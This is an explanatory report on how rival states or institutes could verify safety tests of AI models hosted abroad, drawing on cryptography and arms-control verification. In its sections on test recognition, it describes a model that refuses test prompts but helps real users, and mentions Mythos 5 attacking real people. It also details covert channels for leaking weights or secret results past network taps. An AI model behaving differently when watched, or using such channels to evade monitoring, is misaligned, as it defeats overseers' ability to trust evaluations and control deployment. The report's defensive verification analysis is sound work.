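All these methods are harder to use on a closed model, because the institute has no trusted copy. After release, it could still compare the interface it used for the test with the public one by sending harmless prompts from an account the developer does not recognise. A clear difference would suggest that the developer had given the testers a special version, but it would not prove bad faith, since testers often ask for a version with fewer safeguards.

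### Zero-knowledge proofs

Cryptography offers a way to check a closed model without a second copy of the weights or a trusted chip. The host runs the model and produces a mathematical proof that the answer came from that calculation. Anyone can check the proof with much less work than repeating the calculation. A zero-knowledge proof also reveals nothing about the weights. Allen and colleagues warn that people in the cryptocurrency business often use "zero-knowledge" for proofs that are merely short, so a developer should check that the system hides its weights.

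Checking a calculation can take less computation than doing it. Most of a model's work is multiplying tables of numbers. Suppose the host claims that table A times table B equals table C. The institute picks a list of random numbers, multiplies B by the list, multiplies A by the result, and compares the answer with C times the list. This takes far fewer steps than multiplying A by B, and a false C will almost always fail this test. Proof systems for language models use more elaborate random checks, and the host first commits to the weights so that it can't choose convenient ones later.

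In the running example, the developer would publish a commitment to its weights, and the host would attach a proof to each answer. If the host changed a recipe to a refusal, it could not produce a valid proof. This would hold even if one government controlled the host, the developer and the chip maker, because the check relies on mathematics and the institute's own computer.

The obstacle is the amount of computation the host must do. Karvonen and colleagues collect measurements from 2024 and 2025. One system took 2,646 seconds to prove a single token for Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters. For the version with 13 billion, another system, zkLLM, took 986 seconds to commit and 803 seconds to prove each pass through the model. Jin and colleagues put the overhead of such systems at thousands of times the computation needed for normal operation.

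If every token needed a separate 803-second proof, one machine would take more than seven years to prove 1,000 answers of 300 tokens each. It might be possible to prove a whole finished answer in one pass, just as the institute can check one in a single pass, which would cut the time to about nine days. The host could also commit to all its answers and prove only a random sample, which Cankaya mentions as an alternative to recomputing them. At one pass per answer, proving a sample of 150 would take about 33 hours.

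That would be manageable for a model with 13 billion parameters. But if proving time grew in proportion to model size, the same 150 proofs would take over four months for a model with 1.3 trillion parameters, unless many machines shared the work. For now, an institute could consider these proofs for a small model, but not for a frontier model in a two-week window. The proofs would also leave the institute's prompts exposed, because the host has to read a prompt to run the model and prove the answer.

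### A model that recognises the test

All these methods check that an answer came from the right weights, so they can't detect a model that behaves differently when it suspects a test. Suppose the model recognises the institute's pathogen prompts as a test and refuses them, although it would help a customer who asked more naturally. A second machine would produce the same refusal, and a zero-knowledge proof would confirm that the refusal came from the right weights.

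Models can misjudge whether a situation is real, as the investigation of Mythos 5's attack on real people found. The House Homeland Security Committee warns that the behaviour of Chinese models can differ "in ways ordinary evaluations may not detect".

Having the weights helps with this problem but does not solve it. An institute with its own copy can rewrite its prompts thousands of times in private to make them resemble ordinary use, and can examine or change the model's internal activity. With a closed model on a foreign host, the institute gets fewer attempts and depends on the developer for access to the model's internals.

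### A deployed model that differs from the tested one

The developer might also pass the test with one model and sell another, perhaps only because it has updated the model since.

If the developer publishes a commitment to the model's weights before the test, it can't later claim that the institute tested some other file. After release, spot checks, proofs or attestation could show whether customers' answers come from the committed weights. If they don't, the institute knows to ask for a new test. A commitment doesn't help with a model that recognises tests, because the same weights can behave one way during tests and another way in use.

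Even an honest developer may need several commitments for one product. GLM-5.2 exists in full and compressed versions, which have different hashes. CAISI had to work out which one Z.ai's customers were using. The filters and hidden instructions around a model are usually separate from its weights, so the developer should commit to those too. In Concordia's test of DeepSeek, a commitment to the weights alone would have been the same whether the filters were on or off.

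## What arms control learned about measuring on another state's soil

Since the 1970s, governments have tried to build instruments that could operate on a rival's territory, under the rival's guard, and still give results both sides believed. Some are in daily use, and others never got past the prototype stage. An institute testing an AI model on infrastructure controlled by another nation has many of the same problems.

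### Listening for nuclear tests

The Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963 restricted nuclear testing to underground sites, and a 1974 treaty capped underground tests at 150 kilotons, about ten times the Hiroshima bomb. A lower cap would have required a way to detect much smaller explosions. Their faint tremors are easily lost in the earth's natural noise, especially if the tester sets off the bomb in a cavity that muffles it. Sandia National Laboratories' *Verification of Arms Control Treaties* (1989) estimates that the monitoring stations would have to be between 100 and 1,000 kilometres apart. In a country as large as the Soviet Union, some would have to be inside its borders. In the late 1970s, Sandia, an American weapons laboratory, built an unattended station for this purpose in less than 18 months.

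Protecting the sensor itself was fairly easy. Engineers could put the seismometers in a steel tube, lower it into a borehole and fill the hole with concrete, and the seismometers would detect anyone who tried to dig them out. But the inspected country could still intercept the signal and replace the data from a nuclear test with a recording of a quiet day.

Encrypting the data with a secret key would prevent the inspected country from faking it convincingly, because the country would not have the key. But the country also could not read what the station was sending. The station might contain an extra instrument that measured details of a weapon's design, or spied on a nearby base, and sent the results home with the earthquake data.

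Gustavus Simmons, a mathematician at Sandia, tried to satisfy both the monitoring country, which needed data that nobody could forge, and the inspected country, which needed to read every message before it left. With a single secret key, these needs conflict, because anyone who can use the key to read a message can also use it to forge one. The monitoring country could hand over each key just after sending the message, but any stolen secret in it would already have left.

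Cryptography with two matching keys removed the conflict. The station would use a private key to produce each message, and the inspected country would hold the public key in advance. The country could read each message and check that it contained only seismic data before forwarding it, but could not forge one, because the public key can decode messages but not create them.

The monitoring country might still forge data to accuse its rival of a secret test if it had kept a copy of the private key. One solution was for the sealed package to generate its own keys after both countries had closed it. Simmons's *How to insure that data acquired to verify treaty compliance are trustworthy* (1988) describes a more general one, in which two or more parties each add their own authentication to the same data. A forger would need all of them to cooperate, so each party has to trust only the part it supplied.

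### Messages hidden in signatures

Simmons also found a flaw in the two-key solution. If the station's software could produce two encrypted versions of the same message, and the public key decrypted both to the same text, the station could send the first to mean 0 and the second to mean 1. The inspected country would decrypt the message, find nothing wrong and forward it, along with one hidden bit. Simmons called this a subliminal channel.

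Digital signatures turned out to have room for much longer hidden messages. Simmons (1985), in *The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures*, used a scheme by the cryptographer Taher ElGamal as an example. The signer has a secret key *u* and picks a new random number *r* for each signature. The signature on a message *m* consists of two numbers, *x* and *y*. The software calculates *x* from *r*, and then finds a *y* that satisfies:

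m = ux + ry

The two sides only have to leave the same remainder when divided by a public number. In a toy version, that number is 22, the secret key is 3 and the message is 2. If the signer picks 7 as the random number, the scheme gives *x* = 17 and *y* = 15. This works because 3 × 17 + 7 × 15 = 156, which leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 22.

An outsider can see 2, 17 and 15 and confirm that the signature is valid. But an accomplice who also knows the secret key can solve the equation for *r* and recover the 7. If the signer chose 7 deliberately, it has sent a secret message inside a valid signature. With the much larger numbers in a real system, the inspected country would have no practical way to tell a chosen number from a random one.

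The danger was clearest in an American plan of 1978 to shuffle about 100 missiles among 1,000 silos, so that the Soviet Union could count the missiles without knowing where to aim. A Soviet sensor in each silo would send a signed message saying whether a missile was there. Ten bits hidden in that message would have been enough to identify the silo. The United States dropped the plan because of its cost, according to ScienceBlogs' *Revisited the mystery of the faulty disarmament protocol* (2018). The article also mentions a reader's suspicion that Simmons misremembered which missile was involved.

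One remedy is a signature scheme that allows only one valid signature for each message, so the signer has nothing to choose. Another is to let the inspected country help choose the random numbers. *Subliminal-Free Authentication and Signature* (Desmedt, 1988) proposed that the inspected country's equipment alter each exchange in transit, adding its own random numbers while preserving the proof that the message is genuine. Desmedt warned that a sender could also hide information outside the signature, such as by delaying some messages slightly. The inspected country therefore has to control the timing of messages as well as their content.

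### How the test-ban stations work today

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 has never entered into force, but its monitoring network has around 300 facilities. They monitor for explosions underground, in the oceans and in the air, and sample the air for radioactive particles. *Authentication of data for monitoring a comprehensive test ban treaty*, a Sandia paper from 1996, recommended public-key signatures for a treaty with many members. Such signatures suit a large treaty because they let every member check the data without being able to forge it.

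Sandia National Laboratories' *Authentication of Data from the International Monitoring System (IMS)* (2014) describes the system that resulted. A security token at each station generates the private key, and the station signs its data in small batches. The data centre in Vienna and the members' own centres check the signatures, and the Vienna centre does not use data that fail this check to detect explosions. Commands to the station need signatures too. The equipment sits in a locked vault or building with a switch that reports when someone opens it. *Technical Training for PKI Operators for IMS Radionuclide and Waveform Stations*, a course that the treaty's organisation (the CTBTO) scheduled for April 2026, taught station staff to generate keys and install certificates.

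The stations sign their data with ECDSA, a scheme that uses a new random number for each signature and so leaves room for hidden messages. This matters less than it would have in the 1970s, because the country where a station stands usually owns and operates it, and all members can receive the data. The greater risk now is that the operator will tamper with its own station. Analysts therefore also compare each station's signals with the rest of the network, since a country that falsified one station's data to hide a tremor would have to explain why neighbouring stations had recorded it.

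A signature cannot ensure that a station keeps transmitting. In August 2019, an explosion at a missile test site in northern Russia released radioactive material, and within days several Russian air-sampling stations stopped sending data. A Russian deputy foreign minister said that supplying the data was voluntary. At least two of the stations later resumed transmitting and sent data from the gap.

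### Inspecting a warhead without seeing it

A treaty to dismantle warheads would need more intrusive measurement, because inspectors would have to confirm that a sealed container held a real warhead. Plutonium gives off gamma rays and neutrons that a detector can pick up through the container, but a full recording of this radiation would reveal secrets of the weapon's design. If the inspectors came from a country without nuclear weapons, showing them the recording could also break the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which forbids nuclear states from helping others to make a bomb.

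An information barrier is meant to let inspectors check a container without seeing the measurement itself. A detector and a computer sit inside a shielded box. The computer compares the measurement with agreed limits, and the box displays only a green or red light. The inspectors must be sure that green means the container passed, and the inspected state that the box will not store or transmit anything beyond that result.

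Either side could exploit a box it supplied. The inspectors could hide a memory chip in theirs. The inspected state could rig its box to show green whenever an operator held a certain switch, whatever was in the container.

The side that handles the box last also has an advantage. Suppose both countries examine it on Monday and find nothing wrong, and the inspected state then locks it in its own storeroom until Tuesday's measurement. The inspectors can infer little from Monday's examination about the box they use on Tuesday. They can't examine it afterwards either, because the inspected state won't let a device leave the country once it has measured a warhead. The two sides therefore need to guard or seal the box together from the last examination until the measurement is over.

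### The Trilateral Initiative and the UK–Norway exercises

The United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) worked on this problem from 1996 to 2002 in the Trilateral Initiative. The two countries had plutonium from dismantled weapons and wanted the IAEA to confirm that it stayed out of new weapons, but some of it was still in secret weapon parts. The three agreed to check a few properties, such as whether a container held plutonium, whether the plutonium was weapons-grade, and whether there was more than a set amount. Weapons-grade plutonium contains little of the isotope plutonium-240, so they set the limit at one part plutonium-240 to ten parts plutonium-239.

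In a related demonstration at Los Alamos in August 2000, American scientists measured a real weapon component behind an information barrier while a Russian delegation watched. A Russian laboratory in Sarov later built its own system and demonstrated it in 2009 with unclassified plutonium sources. Such systems had an open mode, in which inspectors could see all the data from a harmless sample, and a closed mode, in which they saw only the indicator lights.

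By the time the initiative ended, the three parties had a model legal agreement, but neither country ever submitted plutonium under it. The technical work had shown that an information barrier could measure secret objects, but it had not settled how the IAEA could trust a device that the inspected state had built or had to approve. The open mode helps only if the device behaves the same way in the closed mode, and a hidden switch could change its behavior.

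Britain and Norway began a similar project in 2007. In their first large exercise, in Norway in 2009, they swapped roles. Norway played a nuclear-armed country dismantling a weapon, and British inspectors tracked the mock weapon through the process with seals, cameras and radiation checks. Radioactive cobalt stood in for the plutonium, so the exercise didn't risk revealing weapon secrets. A second exercise, in Britain in 2010, focused on how to give inspectors access to a sensitive site.

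The two countries also designed a portable information barrier together, using simple, cheap parts so that each could understand the whole device. The early version recognised cobalt, and later work aimed at plutonium. Joint design was an improvement because neither country had to accept the other's finished product. But they still had no complete method for proving that the device used in an inspection matched the design. The device also could not prove that an object was a warhead, because a lump of weapons-grade plutonium might pass the same test. To establish that, inspectors would need to have followed the object from the missile or bomber that carried it.

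### Random selection

If the inspected state has to supply the boxes, it can supply several identical ones and let the inspectors choose. Suppose it supplies ten. The inspectors pick one at random for the measurement and take three others home to dismantle. To cheat, the state needs the box in use to be rigged and the three dismantled ones to be clean. Its best plan is to rig two of the ten, which works only 13 per cent of the time and gives the inspectors a 53 per cent chance of finding a rigged box.

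These odds hold only if the inspectors would recognise a rigged box when they took it apart. If the tampering is too well hidden for them to find, the state can rig all ten and always succeed. Random selection therefore works best with devices simple enough to examine completely.

### Old processors

To make the device simpler, Moritz Kütt and Alexander Glaser, then both at Princeton University, designed an information barrier around the 6502, a 1975 processor that powered the Apple II home computer. They described it in 2019. The 6502 has only about 3,500 transistors, and they are large enough to check under a microscope. Its designers would not have expected it to be used to inspect warheads, so it is very unlikely to contain a trap meant for inspectors.

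The prototype could process radiation measurements, which shows that an information barrier doesn't need a modern chip. A country could still tamper with an old processor today, or sell a modern copy as an original, but inspectors would be much more likely to notice either than to notice tampering with a modern chip.

### Comparing warheads with zero knowledge

Inspectors can also avoid recording the secret at all. In 2014 Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston proposed a physical version of a zero-knowledge proof, in which inspectors learn that two warheads match but nothing else about either one. The inspectors shine neutrons through each warhead onto detectors filled with tiny droplets that turn into bubbles when neutrons hit them. The detectors contain no electronics that someone could rig.

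The inspected state puts some bubbles in each detector beforehand and keeps the number secret. Suppose a real warhead would let through enough neutrons to make 6,000 bubbles in one detector. The state preloads 4,000, and both sides know the total should be 10,000. If the inspectors count about 10,000, they learn only that the object behaved as expected. A fake that let through more neutrons might make 6,500 bubbles, for a total of 10,500. The inspectors would notice the extra 500, because random variation would be only about 100 bubbles.

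The state could try to hide the fake by preloading 3,500 bubbles in the detector meant for it. But the inspectors decide at random which detector goes behind the reference warhead and which goes behind the object under inspection. Half the time they would put the prepared detector behind the reference warhead and get the wrong totals. After five repetitions, the state would have a 3 per cent chance of going undetected.

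A Princeton group tested the method in 2016 with blocks of steel and aluminium in place of a warhead. Different arrangements of the blocks gave visibly different totals, while the totals for matching arrangements differed only by random variation. The experiment supports the physics, but it used no nuclear material. The method also needs a reference warhead that both sides accept as real. Inspectors might take one from a deployed missile picked at random, because a country is unlikely to arm its missiles with fakes.

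### Sharing equipment at civilian nuclear sites

The IAEA's ordinary inspectors face a milder version of this problem. They check that civilian nuclear material is not going into weapons, and at a large plant they sometimes use the operator's own instruments because a second set would be expensive or would not fit. The agency must still be able to reach its own conclusions, so it can test a shared instrument with samples whose contents it knows, seal the parts that matter, and take some measurements with separate equipment. At Japan's Rokkasho reprocessing plant, for example, the IAEA and Japanese inspectors share an on-site laboratory.

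Inspectors can also copy the data before the operator can change it. Sandia and the European Commission's nuclear inspectors developed a device that connects close to an operator's sensor, copies its signal, signs the copy and sends it to the inspectors. The operator keeps using the original signal, and the device must not interfere with it. An operator could still feed the sensor misleading input, so the inspectors have to watch the area around the sensor.

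These arrangements work partly because the operator has less to hide. An accurate measurement of civilian plutonium does not reveal a bomb design, so inspectors can usually see the full data. The IAEA also has a legal right to inspect, and its regular visits give it many chances to notice a change.

### What carries over to AI tests

An enclave in a double-blind test works roughly like an information barrier, because it releases only an agreed result. Three of the arms control methods could improve such a test.

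The most useful lesson is joint custody of the equipment, because a host with physical access to a server can steal its signing keys. The institute and the developer should guard the server together from its last inspection until the end of the test, and decide beforehand what happens to it after that. The server will have held both the weights and the prompts, so neither side should simply keep it. They could destroy its storage together.

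Random selection could protect the institute from a specially prepared machine. If the developer serves its model from 50 machines, the institute could pick one at random and name it a few minutes before the test. To cheat, the developer would then have to prepare all 50, which would also affect its customers. Dismantling spare machines would help less, because nobody could check all of the roughly 80 billion transistors in an NVIDIA H100, which has more than 20 million times as many as the 6502 processor.

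Reporting minimal results would limit what leaks out. In the running example, the enclave could report only whether the model gave more than 50 harmful answers. That is one bit, whereas a malicious program could hide many secrets in the full text of 1,000 answers. But a bare "yes" would not tell the developer what to fix or help the public judge the danger. The two sides might agree to release more detail after both have checked it.

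Simmons's flaw could still affect a test with a one-bit answer. Intel and AMD processors sign their attestation reports with ECDSA, the same scheme as the test-ban stations. Simmons (1998) estimated in *The history of subliminal channels* that popular signature schemes could carry a couple of hundred hidden bits. That is enough for a typical 128-bit encryption key, so a malicious chip could leak the key to the institute's prompts inside a valid report. This would take a compromised chip and an accomplice who could read the hidden message, so the institute has reason to worry only if it fears the chip maker's government.

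Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, points out that all parties can inspect a program down to the last byte and can design it to forget whatever it does not need, whereas a human inspector cannot promise to forget a secret. Comparing two models is much easier than comparing two warheads, because the two sides need only compare hashes of the weights.

### Where the comparison fails

A country that hides a warhead still has to store and guard a heavy radioactive object. Model weights are easy to copy, so a developer can keep a second version of its model on another machine, and inspectors would see no sign of it. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) therefore concentrates on AI chips, which are physical objects and easier to control than data or algorithms.

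Models also change much faster than warheads. A warhead can stay in service for decades with few changes, so it is worth spending years developing a device to inspect it. The UK–Norway project took two years to reach its first large exercise, whereas the institute may have two weeks before a release and could face a new version a month later. The institute would have to agree on equipment and procedures long before it knew which model it would test.

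The computers are a bigger obstacle. An information barrier only has to count particles and compare a few numbers, which an old processor like the 6502 can do. But a 6502 can do perhaps 10,000 small multiplications a second, so a model with 8 billion parameters would need about nine days to produce one token, even if the processor had enough memory. An old processor could safely count the harmful answers and switch on a light, but the answers would still come from modern chips that nobody can fully inspect. Proposed AI verification systems for rival states try to get around this by having separately trusted machines check each other.

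Finally, AI tests have no pass mark as clear as the limit on plutonium-240. Physicists from rival countries can expect to agree on a measurement of the same sample, but two experts may disagree about whether an answer on growing a pathogen is dangerous. A model may also answer differently if it recognises a test, whereas plutonium gives off the same radiation whether or not inspectors are present. The limit of 50 harmful answers is also a policy choice. If the two governments hadn't agreed on it beforehand, the developer's government could accept the machine's count and still reject the institute's conclusion.

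## Designs for rival states that trust no common chip

Suppose the United States and China agree that neither will let a company release a powerful model until the model has taken a safety test written by the other side. The institute in the running example is now Chinese, and its 1,000 secret prompts have to run on an American model, in an American data centre under American guard. The American side, the prover, may want to release a model that would fail, and the Chinese side, the verifier, may want to use the test to steal the weights. When a Chinese company has a new model, the sides swap roles.

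An enclave will not satisfy both sides, because anyone with physical access to the machine or the chip maker's keys may be able to forge its reports. Inspecting the chip does not help much. Researchers have shown that a factory can sabotage a chip by changing only the chemical treatment of the silicon, a change that is almost impossible to find even with an electron microscope.

Recent designs therefore let each side rely on its own computers. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, Cankaya's working draft for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), describes one such design from end to end. Baker and colleagues survey a wider range of methods, as do Harack and colleagues in their report for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. In all three works, the verifier has to find out whether the prover tested its model properly and whether it is running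 any model it never tested, which is a bigger task than verifying a single foreign-hosted test.

### A cheater who has to stay hidden

Cankaya assumes that the prover's government and all its companies may work together to cheat, with the best hackers in the world. But a state that wants to keep the benefits of an agreement has to cheat in secret. The cryptographers Aumann and Lindell call such a party a covert adversary. It has no reason to cheat if:

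chance of detection × cost of being caught > gain from cheating

If releasing an untested model would be worth $10 billion to the prover, and being caught would cost it $100 billion in sanctions and lost trade, any chance of detection above 10 per cent should deter it.

A prover that has to cheat repeatedly is more likely to be caught. If each violation has a 5 per cent chance of detection, 30 violations give a 79 per cent chance of at least one detection. An open attacker can try again after failing, but a covert one is caught the first time it fails. The verifier can therefore combine several imperfect checks instead of relying on a perfect one.

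This argument's weak point is that nobody knows the gain or the cost. A government that expected a secret lead in AI to decide a war might accept almost any penalty. The verifier might also hesitate to punish a large trading partner, and the prover would know that. Cankaya acknowledges that a prover can practise on a copy of the monitoring equipment until it finds an attack that works reliably.

Deterrence protects the verifier better than the prover. The verifier can still respond if it finds out that the prover ran an untested model for a week, but the prover can't get its weights back once the verifier has stolen them. The prover will therefore want equipment that leaks almost nothing.

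### Recording traffic without reading it

Cankaya's design starts with network taps, devices that copy the data passing through a cable. Stock exchanges already use them to keep records of trades. In an AI data centre, the system would work like this:

1. Engineers route every cable between a group of AI chips and the outside world through a tap. The group might contain a few hundred chips.
2. The tap computes a hash of each batch of data and sends only the hashes to the verifier. It runs no software that anyone can change and does not interpret the data.
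3. The prover keeps the original data, along with a list of what each stretch contains, such as a model's answer to a customer.
4. Later, perhaps months afterwards, the verifier picks some of the hashes at random. The prover has to feed the matching data into a closed evaluation environment at the same site.
5. Computers there check the data against the hashes, run the declared model again on the same input and compare the answers. They also check whether the model was on an approved list.
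6. The environment releases an agreed answer. If it finds nothing wrong, this might be only the hashes it checked.

The hashes are commitments, so the prover cannot rewrite its records later. The verifier never receives customers' messages or the weights, and even encrypted copies stay on the prover's site.

The verifier has to trust the tap, so the prover will suspect it of spying. The solution uses optical splitters, which in their simplest form are two glass fibres fused so that some light passes from one into the other. They contain no electronics, and both sides can check them under a microscope. One splitter gives the prover a copy of everything the tap sends out. The prover computes the same hashes from its own records to confirm that the tap sent nothing else.

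The tap could still hide a message in the timing or colour of its light. To prevent this, the prover's equipment turns the light into an electrical signal and back into new light before the signal leaves the building. The prover could change the hashes during this step, so another splitter returns a copy of the new signal to the verifier's tap for comparison.

The prover might also try to smuggle out the results of secret work in ordinary internet traffic, much as a signer can hide a message in a valid signature. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) proposes combining the tap with an "active warden", a device that overwrites every part of a data packet's header that could carry a message and releases packets on a fixed schedule. Some header fields have to be random for security reasons, so the two sides choose them together in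 a way that neither can control. Each side commits to a number before either reveals one, and the warden combines the two by writing a 1 wherever their binary digits differ and a 0 wherever they match. If the prover's number is 1011 and the verifier's is 0110, the result is 1101.

### What could still get past the taps

A prover can still run a secret model inside a data centre that has taps at its edge, but the taps make it hard to get the results out. How hard depends mostly on the answers that the data centre sends to customers.

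If the verifier allows for small rounding differences when it reruns an answer, the prover can hide about 0.1 bits in each token. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that 200,000 chips producing 2,000 tokens a second each could leak 40 million bits a second this way. At that rate, a stolen or secretly trained model of one terabyte could be leaked in under three days. Exact recomputation would prevent this, because the verifier would no longer have to allow for any differences.

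A prover could also fake hardware failures and encode information in the point at which each answer breaks off. With about 96 real failures a day in a data centre of this size, it could hide roughly 1,000 bits a day without raising the failure rate. Sending out the same model at that speed would take around 20 million years. But a short message could still be valuable, since a few hundred bits might be enough to send the result of a secret model's month of work on a military problem.

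Cankaya also describes a way to check that a machine has no room for a secret model. The verifier fills the machine's memory with random data, then asks for random pieces of it and times the replies. A server can read its own memory in about a fifth of a microsecond or less, while fetching the data from another server adds one or two microseconds. If the server answers every request in time, its memory must be full of the verifier's data. Wiping the working memory of a few hundred chips this way would take tens of minutes, and wiping their disks would take hours. Cankaya knows of no demonstration that a probe on the network can distinguish one server's memory from another's.

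Finally, the prover could send signals through power lines or by radio. Cankaya recommends filters and jamming, and thinks it is realistic to limit such channels to less than about 1,000 bits a second, but not to eliminate them.

### Computers that check each other

The closed evaluation environment is the most sensitive part of the system because it handles readable weights and customers' data. Cankaya proposes at least three small computer clusters, all cut off from the outside world. The prover, the verifier and a third party would each supply one. Together the clusters might fill only three racks, so they would be much easier to guard than a whole data centre.

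Each cluster receives the same data through optical splitters and computes its own verdict. The environment releases the result only if all the verdicts match. The prover's computers cannot pass a forbidden model unless the verifier's computers reach the same verdict. The verifier's computers also cannot leak part of the weights through the result, because their output would no longer match the others'. This protection assumes that the clusters don't share a flaw, so they should have different suppliers and as little common software as possible.

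A cluster could still leak one bit by disagreeing on purpose. The two sides therefore need to agree in advance how many disagreements they will accept before investigating.

Neither side is likely to have trustworthy computers fast enough to run a frontier model. Cankaya proposes pairing a very simple trusted computer with a fast untrusted one. The trusted computer sends the fast one the model and a prompt but withholds the answer that the prover recorded, so a rigged machine can't simply copy it. The trusted computer then compares the new answer with the recorded one.

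This may not be enough if the chips in the data centre and the evaluation environment share a hidden flaw. If a certain phrase in a prompt makes both sets of chips turn a recipe into a refusal, the answers will match, and comparing them won't reveal the flaw. Baker and colleagues recognise the danger of rerunning work on the prover's type of chip, and suggest also converting the program to run on the verifier's own hardware. They also mention imitating the prover's chips in software, but an expert they interviewed warned that this could cost about 10,000 times as much as the original computation, making it affordable only for very small samples.

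### Telling an error from a violation

When a check fails, the evaluation environment can't show whether the prover cheated. A cosmic ray might have flipped a bit in memory, or an engineer might have recorded the wrong software version. Cankaya distinguishes three kinds of failure:

- **The prover can't supply data that match a hash.** It has failed the check outright.
- **The data match, but rerunning the model gives a different answer.** The prover may have lied about the model or its settings, or there may be a technical fault.
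- **The clusters in the evaluation environment disagree.** Nothing leaves the environment, and both sides look for the cause.

The agreement will soon collapse if the verifier treats every fault as a violation, but if it accepts every excuse, the prover can cheat and blame the equipment. Cankaya therefore wants the two sides to test the system first to learn how often accidental faults occur.

Suppose the tests show that faults spoil one check in 10,000, and the verifier makes 3,000 checks a month. It should expect a mismatch about once every three months. Three or more in one month would happen by chance only about once in 23 years, so the verifier would have good reason to investigate. A careful cheater could try to stay within the normal rate, but that would limit how much it could cheat.

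Both sides also need to agree on what happens next. Baker and colleagues suggest starting with a request for clarification, followed by a focused investigation and more intrusive checks. The verifier could then demand a temporary shutdown of the machines in question or impose a partial penalty. Cankaya leaves the investigation out of the design, treating it as partly political. This is a serious gap, because the prover will be deterred only if it expects the investigation to reach a conclusion.

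### The Oxford report and its neutral data centre

Harack and colleagues tried to find methods that would survive bad luck. They made four pessimistic assumptions:

- Companies will be able to train large models across many small data centres with little loss of efficiency, so inspecting only the largest sites will not be enough.
- Algorithms may improve quickly, so a given number of chips will produce much more capable models.
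- Armies and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret work.
- Future treaties may have to regulate even that secret work in detail.

They propose two ways to record what happens in the prover's data centre. One uses the confidential computing features in existing AI chips, and the other uses narrow-purpose devices in the network, much like Cankaya's taps. Because these devices do only simple jobs, they do not need the most advanced manufacturing. Rival states could make them together in an older chip factory, or test them together afterwards.

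The prover then sends encrypted data to a mutually verified data centre, which both sides have built, inspected and guarded together. The verifier sends its secret tests there. The machines check the data against the earlier commitments, run the tests, publish the result and delete everything else. As with the devices for measuring warheads, both sides have to inspect new equipment together.

The report places this shared data centre in neutral territory. A neutral site would reassure the institute in the example, because American officials could not enter at will. But the developer's weights would have to leave the United States, and either side might put pressure on the neutral country. The report suggests that several neutral sites in different countries could provide independent checks of important results. That would make it harder to corrupt a result but easier to steal the weights.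 Cankaya's arrangement avoids this risk by keeping the data at home, although every monitored site would then contain equipment that the prover suspects.

Harack and colleagues suggest putting data centres in shipping containers for armed forces that can't reveal where their computers are. Both sides would inspect a container, seal it and fit it with sensors. The prover could then move it anywhere while the container kept sending reports. They call the idea highly speculative. They worry, among other things, that the verifier could set off a small earthquake and locate the container from the exact time its sensors recorded the shaking.

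The report estimates which kinds of agreement states could verify in 2025, and which they could verify after five years of serious effort:

| Example of an agreement | In 2025 | After five years |
|---|---|---|
| Share knowledge of AI risks | Yes, with political limits | Yes, with political limits |
| Share AI chips | Yes, with political limits | Yes, with political limits |
| Pool resources for a common goal | Yes | Yes |
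| Detect and respond to emergencies in computer systems | No | Maybe |
| Regulate what data centres compute | No | Yes |
| Regulate AI-enabled weapons | Very limited | Limited |

Requiring every model to pass a test before release would regulate what data centres compute, so the report's answer is "not yet". Its "yes" after five years depends on governments paying for the research and letting each other's engineers in. That "yes" is also an expert judgment about equipment that nobody had built, so it deserves less confidence than the table suggests.

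### Who checks a secret test

If the Chinese institute keeps its prompts secret, the American developer has to let a rival test its most valuable model with software the developer can't inspect. The institute might design the prompts to extract commercial secrets, or design the grader to mark harmless answers as dangerous to keep a competitor off the market. Harack and colleagues call this the "Who watches the watchers?" problem.

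Limiting the output to pass or fail reduces the risk of theft. Baker and colleagues suggest that an agreed program could let the test query the model but not read individual weights. The institute could also reveal more of its test, but that would make cheating easier.

An unfair grader is harder to deal with, because a pass-or-fail result could hide it. Harack and colleagues propose "meta-evaluations" to show that a secret test does what its author claims. For example, the two sides could first run the test on several public models whose behaviour they both know. A fair test should fail a model that readily gives pathogen recipes and pass one that has no such knowledge. This check would expose a crude fraud, but it could miss a rule in the grader that affected only the American model. Harack and colleagues accept that such methods may never be perfect.

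### Six layers of verification

Baker and colleagues don't rely on a single system. They describe six largely independent layers, each of which could in principle check a whole agreement:

| Layer | How it would work | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Features in AI chips | Chips sign records of the work they do | Unfixable flaws and suppliers that one side distrusts |
| Network taps | Devices compare traffic with the declared work | The most thorough taps need redesigned equipment |
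| Physical sensors | Power meters and other sensors show whether chips did more work than declared | Wide margins of error |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations, perhaps for a reward | Few people may know, and they may be loyal |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff | Staff may lie convincingly |
| Intelligence | Agencies use spies, hacking and intercepted messages | Other countries can't easily check the findings |

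The last three layers could start soonest because they need no new technology. They also make the technical layers harder to defeat. To tamper with thousands of chips, a government would need engineers, guards and managers, any of whom might reveal the tampering. OpenAI named 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google named 1,254 for its first Gemini models. But Baker and colleagues expect automation to reduce the number of people involved, and a government could use a small, closely watched team. Harack and colleagues also value these methods for their speed but would not make an agreement depend on them.

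The three works differ in how much they are designed to detect. Baker and colleagues look for the use of thousands of AI chips over several months, so they can accept some error. Cankaya argues that a cheater could hide too much within totals of chip use, and wants a record that identifies each run of a model. For the release rule, Cankaya seems right, since a developer could serve an untested model to a small group of customers without noticeably changing a data centre's power bill.

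Cankaya and colleagues also mention a 2024 MIRI report in which Scher and Thiergart considered using network equipment to limit how fast groups of chips can exchange data. Training usually needs much faster connections than answering questions does, so a low limit would let a company serve a model but make it hard to train a new one. Limiting connection speed is simpler than checking individual answers, but it could not show whether the model being served had passed its test. Scher and Thiergart also argued that giving inspectors more access could often make up for technology that does not exist yet.

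### New chips or added equipment

Researchers disagree about whether to build verification into AI chips or add it from outside. Supporters of building it in point out that a chip can record exactly what it computes, while outside equipment has to infer this. A chip could also block forbidden work.

The extra circuits can be small. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, reviews Petrie's proposal for security blocks that count down an authorised allowance of computation. Ten thousand of them would take up less than 1 per cent of an NVIDIA H100. In another design, a separate guard processor sits with the AI chip in a tamper-proof case and monitors everything that goes in or out. NVIDIA's chips already count their calculations, but the counters are for finding faults, and someone who controls the firmware could probably interfere with them.

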